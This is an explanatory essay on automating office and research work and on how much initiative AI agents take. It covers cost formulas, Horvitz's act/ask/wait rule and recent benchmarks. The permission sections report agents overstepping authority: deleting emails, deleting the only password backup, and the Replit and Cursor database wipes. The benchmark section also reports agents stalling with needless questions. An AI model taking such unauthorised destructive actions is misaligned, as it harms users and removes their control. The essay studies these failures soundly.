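1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Speeding up 80% of a researcher's work tenfold makes the whole job only 3.6 times as fast. The remaining fifth then takes 71% of the time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a possible limit on OpenAI's progress, along with the supply of computing power.

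For now, much of the work left to people is deciding what to try. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

### What it costs to teach, program or pay someone

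Suppose a clerk's time costs $1 per invoice. Software costs 30 cents per invoice to run and spot-check, and each mistake costs $15 to put right. Setting it up, including the demonstrations, costs $10,000. If F is the cost of setting up, h the clerk's cost per invoice, m the software's, e the error rate and K the cost of a mistake, the software pays for itself after

N = F / (h − m − eK)

invoices. With errors on 2% of invoices, that is 25,000. With errors on 4%, it is 100,000, and with errors on 5%, the software costs more than the clerk however many invoices it files. At an error rate of 4%, halving the cost of setting up would bring the figure down to 50,000, while halving the error rate would bring it down to 25,000. Cheap demonstrations therefore help less than one might expect if they produce a less reliable system.

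Writing rules by hand raises F, but for a supplier whose invoices never change their layout, it can bring e close to zero.

Published figures cover only parts of this comparison. GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data for a new task, but only after pretraining on half a million hours of recordings of people wearing low-cost devices. NPR found that a textile worker in Karur received $2.60 an hour for recording. At that rate, half a million hours would cost $1.3 million in payments to workers, before any equipment or computing, or $1,300 per task if spread over a thousand tasks. Physical Intelligence is reportedly not yet charging its partners for the fine-tuning service, so its price is unknown.

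For computer work, an AI may learn more efficiently from trial and error than from demonstrations. OpenAI trained its 2025 ChatGPT agent largely by letting it attempt tasks and grading the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* calls this far more efficient than collecting thousands of demonstrations of every click and keystroke. The method replaces people's time with computing, though, and one developer guessed that the training used about 100,000 times as much computing as the company's first attempt in 2017.

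Running the agents also costs money. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would be $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays this on top of the researcher's salary, presumably because it expects the researcher to get much more done.

Where wages are low, the same calculation makes people the cheaper option. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur, earns $90 a month. Even if a $10,000 robot could do her whole job without help, and electricity and repairs were free, it would take more than nine years to pay for itself.

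## Acting without being asked

A good clerk sometimes does useful things that nobody asked for, such as phoning to query an invoice that a supplier has sent twice. The systems described so far, by contrast, start when someone gives them an instruction, a demonstration or something to work on, like a pile of laundry. Software trained on the clerk's work would need the skill to make that phone call at the right time, the judgment to tell whether it was welcome, and the authority to make it.

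### What counts as initiative

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, judges whether an action shows initiative by comparing it with the instructions in force when the system takes it. The system must have supplied something those instructions left open, such as the goal, the moment to act or the decision to look something up. It must also have had the option of doing nothing, and it must have chosen the action by estimating what the user wants and what the consequences would be.

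A scheduled job, such as a reminder set for nine o'clock, does not meet this definition because the user has already decided what the computer will do and when. Neither does a substep of a requested task. A robot asked to fold the bottom towel in a pile has to lift the others off, so moving them is part of the request even though nobody mentioned them.

Actions taken under standing instructions are harder to classify. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an action as proactive if it serves a standing commitment, because no direct instruction is in force when the action happens. It excludes a thermostat, because the threshold determines in advance whether, when and how the thermostat acts. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, whether such an action is proactive depends on how much the instruction leaves undecided.

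An office program that orders printer paper can show different degrees of initiative. If the manager told it to order five packs whenever fewer than two are left, it shows no more initiative than a thermostat. If the manager told it to keep the office supplied, it shows some initiative, because it has to choose when to order and how much. If nobody gave it any instructions about paper and it ordered some after processing three emails about an empty printer, it shows more, because it also chose the goal.

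When a coding agent changes a shared function because it contains the bug the user reported, the change is a substep of the task. If the agent then finds an unrelated rounding error in the payment code and fixes it too, it has taken the initiative, however good the fix. Mentioning the error without touching the code also goes beyond the request, but it leaves the decision to the user.

A robot's behaviour does not always show whether it is taking initiative. Moving blocks to reach a bowl is a substep of a task, while tidying blocks off the floor unasked looks like initiative. But the robots running GEN-1.5 that sorted blocks unasked may only have continued a pattern from pretraining, without estimating what their owner wanted. One could test this by leaving a child's half-built tower among the blocks. A robot that tidied away the tower too would probably be continuing such a pattern.

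Even when an instruction is precise and an agent can find it again, the agent may still have to judge when to carry it out. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved. If the slides later come up in a discussion of revisions, it is still too early to share them. On a test of such delayed tasks, giving one Claude Haiku model a standard search of its past records lowered its miss rate from 46% to 37% but raised its false-alarm rate from 58% to 75%. The paper's own method, which stores each pending task with its condition for acting and checks new messages against it, brought misses down to 32% and false alarms to 8%.

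### Act, ask or wait

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for deciding whether software should act without being asked. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated how likely a user was to want to schedule something each time they opened an email. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted that, or do nothing.

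The rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected value. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants it and −2 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants the action, a little less than acting because it takes the user's time, and −0.1 if not. Waiting is worth 0 either way. Then

value of acting = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

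value of asking = 0.8p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.1

Asking is better than waiting when 0.9p − 0.1 > 0, or p > 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 3p − 2 > 0.9p − 0.1, or p > 0.90. The system should therefore wait when p is below 0.11, ask when it is between 0.11 and 0.90, and act when it is above 0.90. If the system could not ask, it should act whenever p was above 0.67, so being able to ask raises the threshold for acting from 0.67 to 0.90.

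An action that is hard to reverse moves the upper threshold. If an unwanted action costs c instead of 2, acting beats asking only when

p > (c − 0.1) / (c + 0.1)

| Unwanted action | Cost c | Act without asking only above |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a calendar page | 0.2 | 33% |
| Ordering paper that the shop will take back | 2 | 90% |
| Paying a supplier who may not return the money | 20 | 99% |
| Deleting the only copy of the accounts | 200 | 99.9% |

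A program that is 95% sure should order the paper but ask before paying the supplier. The lower threshold stays at 0.11 because it depends only on the values of asking and waiting.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, which is hard to check for those at the bottom of the table. A developer would need about 3,000 cases with no unwanted actions to be 95% confident that the program was wrong less than once in 1,000 cases.

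The values also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. His team also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before LookOut offered to help, so the program waited longer on those messages.

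Systems can also do part of the job. When LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Tang and colleagues list assistance, such as a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject, as a separate option between asking and acting. If a draft is worth 0.9 when the user wants it and −0.2 when the user does not, and the other options keep their original values, drafting is the best choice for any p between 0.50 and 0.95. Drafting suits the duplicate invoice, since software could write the query to the supplier and leave the clerk to send it.

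### Why demonstrations teach this poorly

Behaviour cloning could in principle teach a policy when to start a task, but the usual training data leaves that decision out. In supervised fine-tuning, every example begins with a request, so the model never has to decide whether an answer is needed. A robot demonstration similarly begins when an operator starts recording, after someone has decided that, for example, a towel needs folding.

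Recording a clerk's whole day would capture the moments between tasks. But when a clerk opens an email and does nothing, the recording seldom shows whether the clerk rightly decided to leave it alone, put it off until later, or missed the problem. A model that imitates all three equally will learn to overlook problems as well as to leave alone emails that need no action.

Inaction would also dominate the data. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a desktop assistant that checks every 15 seconds whether to offer help, or 1,920 times in an eight-hour day. If a clerk starts four unrequested tasks a day, a policy that never acts matches the clerk's behavior at 99.8% of those checks. Collections of good suggestions can have the opposite bias. In Liu and colleagues' training data, moments when the assistant should help far outnumbered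 the rest, so they had to give those moments less weight.

LookOut avoided this problem by tracking what users did next. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program stored the message as one that called for scheduling, and otherwise as one that did not. The first version was trained on about 500 messages of each kind. Tracking users' behavior produces examples of when not to act without anyone having to label them, but only for things users would have done anyway. For example, if a clerk never notices a duplicate invoice, the recording will mark the duplicate as unimportant.

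People can also correct a system by accepting or rejecting its suggestions, as *HALO* (2026) reports that users of some early agents did. But Tang and colleagues warn that this feedback is selective. A rejection shows that the system should not have made a suggestion, but nobody reports the help it failed to offer. A system that learns only from rejections could make fewer and fewer suggestions, and one that learns to maximise acceptances may stick to easy ones.

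### What current models notice, and when they step in

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether a chatbot can act on something the user implied but did not say. It contains 198 conversations with 624 triggers, points where a good reply would go beyond the request. Some triggers depend on one detail and others on several combined. The hardest kind, called recovery, comes after the user signals that the task is finished. In one example, a user who has finished preparing for an event mentions loading the car the next day. One model wished them a safe drive, while another suggested packing in reverse order so that the projector stand and extension cord would come out first.

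Across 16 models, the best pass rates were 73% on triggers with a single detail and 75% on those that combined several, but only 37% on recovery triggers. Fourteen of the models passed fewer than 20% of the recovery triggers. Ability in other areas did not help much with recovery. For example, Kimi K2.6 was close to GPT-5.5 on programming and mathematics but passed 7% of recovery triggers, compared with GPT-5.5's 37%. Most failed replies either repeated work already done or ended with a general pleasantry.

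Harfi and colleagues think this is a matter of habit more than ability. They gave one model the scoring criteria for each recovery trigger and had it reply again. When people preferred one of the two replies, they chose the new one 80% of the time. This is good evidence that people like relevant help they did not ask for, but weaker evidence that the model could have found the right thing to say by itself, because the criteria specified what kind of help to give. The pairs of replies could still serve as training comparisons.

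Tang and colleagues note that the benchmark tests models only at turns chosen in advance, where help is always appropriate. It therefore does not measure restraint, so a model that volunteered advice after every message could score well and still be exhausting to use.

Liu and colleagues asked whether a language model is needed to decide when to act, and found that a small network could do it better than the language models they tried. The network represents computer use as a graph that links each event to the files, applications and web pages it involves, so repeated edits to the same script all connect to one node. For each event, the network estimates whether help is needed and which items matter, and calls a language model only if it decides to step in. A decision takes 11 milliseconds on a server, compared with 40 to 3,927 milliseconds for the language models.

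The network was still not very accurate. Given one event that needed help and one that did not, it scored the first higher 74% of the time, against 67% for the best language model tested and 50% for guessing. The language models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, so the result does not show that the strongest models would do worse than the network. In the main comparison, the network's calibration error was 0.33, meaning that its stated probabilities were typically about 33 percentage points away from how often help was needed. Horvitz's rule would lead to poor decisions with estimates like these, particularly when mistakes have serious consequences.

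At least on this benchmark, knowing what the help should be about mattered more than knowing when to offer it. When the researchers called the language model at every event, with the same information about which items mattered, a combined score for precision and recall was 3.2 points lower on average than when the network chose the moments. Replacing the chosen items with random ones lowered the score by 8.6 points.

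*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, September 2026) examines what an agent chooses to find out. In its example, a customer wants the boots in a pending order changed to size 8, but gives only a name and postcode. One agent asked for an email address and order number sixteen times and never changed the boots. A better agent uses the name and postcode to find the account. The researchers call this horizontal proactivity because the need is already apparent from the conversation. The agent then uses the account to find the order, and the order to find the right boots in size 8. They call this vertical proactivity because each need becomes apparent only after the previous one is met.

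To train an agent to ask useful questions, researchers stopped it partway through a task, tried eight different questions, and let it continue to the end after each. They then trained it to favour the questions that led to more of the necessary evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way found 90% of the evidence on the benchmark with the longest chains of questions, compared with 78% for the untrained model after the same number of searches. It also more than doubled its success at simulated retail customer service, with no further training.

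The training was better at teaching the model what to ask than when to stop. On another benchmark, where each model could decide when to stop, the trained model asked half as many questions but found slightly less evidence (86% against 88%). Where it did find extra evidence, its final answers improved little. In all these tests, the model started work only in response to a customer or a question.

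*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) removed that starting point in November. An agent in a simulated company had access to one employee's email, chats, calendar and files, and had to find and do the employee's outstanding work without being told what it was. This is close to a standing instruction to look after someone's inbox. On 120 tasks, 17 models scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1. The table shows four of the models.

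| Model | Tasks found | Attempts that ended in a question or a report of being stuck | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 7% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 11% | 0.65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 41% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 55% | 0.33 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the best at finding work, but it stopped so often that six models scored higher overall. Models often stopped because two requests on the same day concerned the same customer account. They took the requests for conflicting rules and asked which one applied. The benchmark penalises this because each request was a separate task and the agent had permission for every change. In a real office, a colleague might have answered the question in a minute, so the low scores exaggerate the harm of stopping.

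The benchmark is more lenient towards unnecessary work, though a supplier might object to getting the same reply twice. Of 1,663 false alarms, 60% were requests that someone had already answered and 28% were requests addressed to a colleague. Of the finished items Grok 4.7 listed, it treated 88% as still open, yet it ranked fourth overall because redundant work did not lower its score.

### Permission is a separate matter

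An action can be useful and harmless even though the system had no right to take it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. She lost nothing, because the deleted emails were only promotions, but she had asked for suggestions and the decision was hers. The researchers borrow this idea from the law of agency, which covers people who act on another person's behalf and under that person's control.

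For this reason, Tang and colleagues treat permission as a hard limit. If it were only a penalty in the calculation, a large enough expected benefit could justify almost anything. The system first removes every action it has no permission to take, and then chooses the best of what remains. Suppose the office program is 99% sure that the manager wants more paper. With the values used earlier, ordering it is worth 0.97 and asking is worth 0.79, but the program should still ask if it has no authority to spend money. Tang and colleagues add that a system should not infer permission from behaviour, so a manager's acceptance of the last ten orders does not authorise the eleventh.

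Zhang and colleagues developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped their authority. In each task, the agent was able to take an action it did not have permission to take. Across 6,864 runs with four models, the agents overstepped 19.2% of the time. This rate is not an estimate for everyday use, because every task was based on a case where an agent had already overstepped.

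Agents overstepped about as often when the forbidden action did direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%), and letting models reason for longer made almost no difference. They overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% when they did not. The gap may be partly because some tasks prompt more questions, but asking can also prevent overstepping directly, since the simulated user refused any forbidden action an agent proposed.

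The wording of a request and the software around a model can matter more than the model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only backup of a company's passwords. Three of them deleted the backup. In another test, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of runs when only that passage was removed. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending mainly on the program that ran it. The rates were lowest with a program designed to ask before continuing.

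Software can also overstep by looking at data without being asked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as phoning an airport unasked, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank records to help with a travel budget. *OverAct* (2026) measures agents against what a user's words literally require, but notes that users may want more than that. Someone who asks for a travel budget, for example, might be glad that the agent checked their bank account.

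Agents that overreach have already done damage outside tests. Qu and colleagues mention an agent on the programming platform Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and one in the code editor Cursor that erased the PocketOS production database and a backup in 2026.

### How much initiative to want

The main argument for more initiative is that people cannot ask for help with a problem they do not know they have. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that a system which only answers requests fails people when they understand their situation least. The owner of a small firm who has never heard of a tax refund will not ask the accounting software to claim it, however well it answers questions.

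Kaur and colleagues also give reasons to limit unrequested action. A system may be confident only because it has missed something important, and acting can then hide the mistake. If software "corrects" an unusual invoice before the clerk sees it, the clerk has no chance to notice that the original was right. The researchers draw on studies of employees, which find that initiative helps where a role allows some freedom and mistakes are easy to correct, but tends to cause conflict when people exceed their authority, even with good intentions.

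False alarms are another reason for restraint, because an assistant that is always on has many chances to interrupt. Suppose it checks 1,920 times a day, help is useful at four of those moments, and it recognises all four. If it also interrupts by mistake at 1% of the others, it adds about 19 unwanted interruptions, and only about one in six of its offers is useful. People may then stop reading its offers, including useful ones such as a warning about a duplicate invoice.

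Much of the disagreement goes away if permission comes in levels. Tang and colleagues suggest separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting outsiders and making irreversible commitments. A firm could let its invoice software look for duplicates and draft queries freely, but require approval before it writes to a supplier or stops a payment. If too many steps need approval, the user ends up supervising work that the software was supposed to take over, as happened with GPT-6.1 Sol.

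Researchers do not yet know how much initiative helps people over months of use. None of the 13 tests and studies that Tang and colleagues compare in their survey followed individual users over the long term, and most used constructed examples, replayed recordings or simulated users. Tang and colleagues propose an experiment in which the system chooses at random between offering help and staying silent when both seem reasonable, and researchers compare what happens to users afterwards. This would also reveal how often people needed help they did not get, which neither demonstrations nor rejected suggestions can show.
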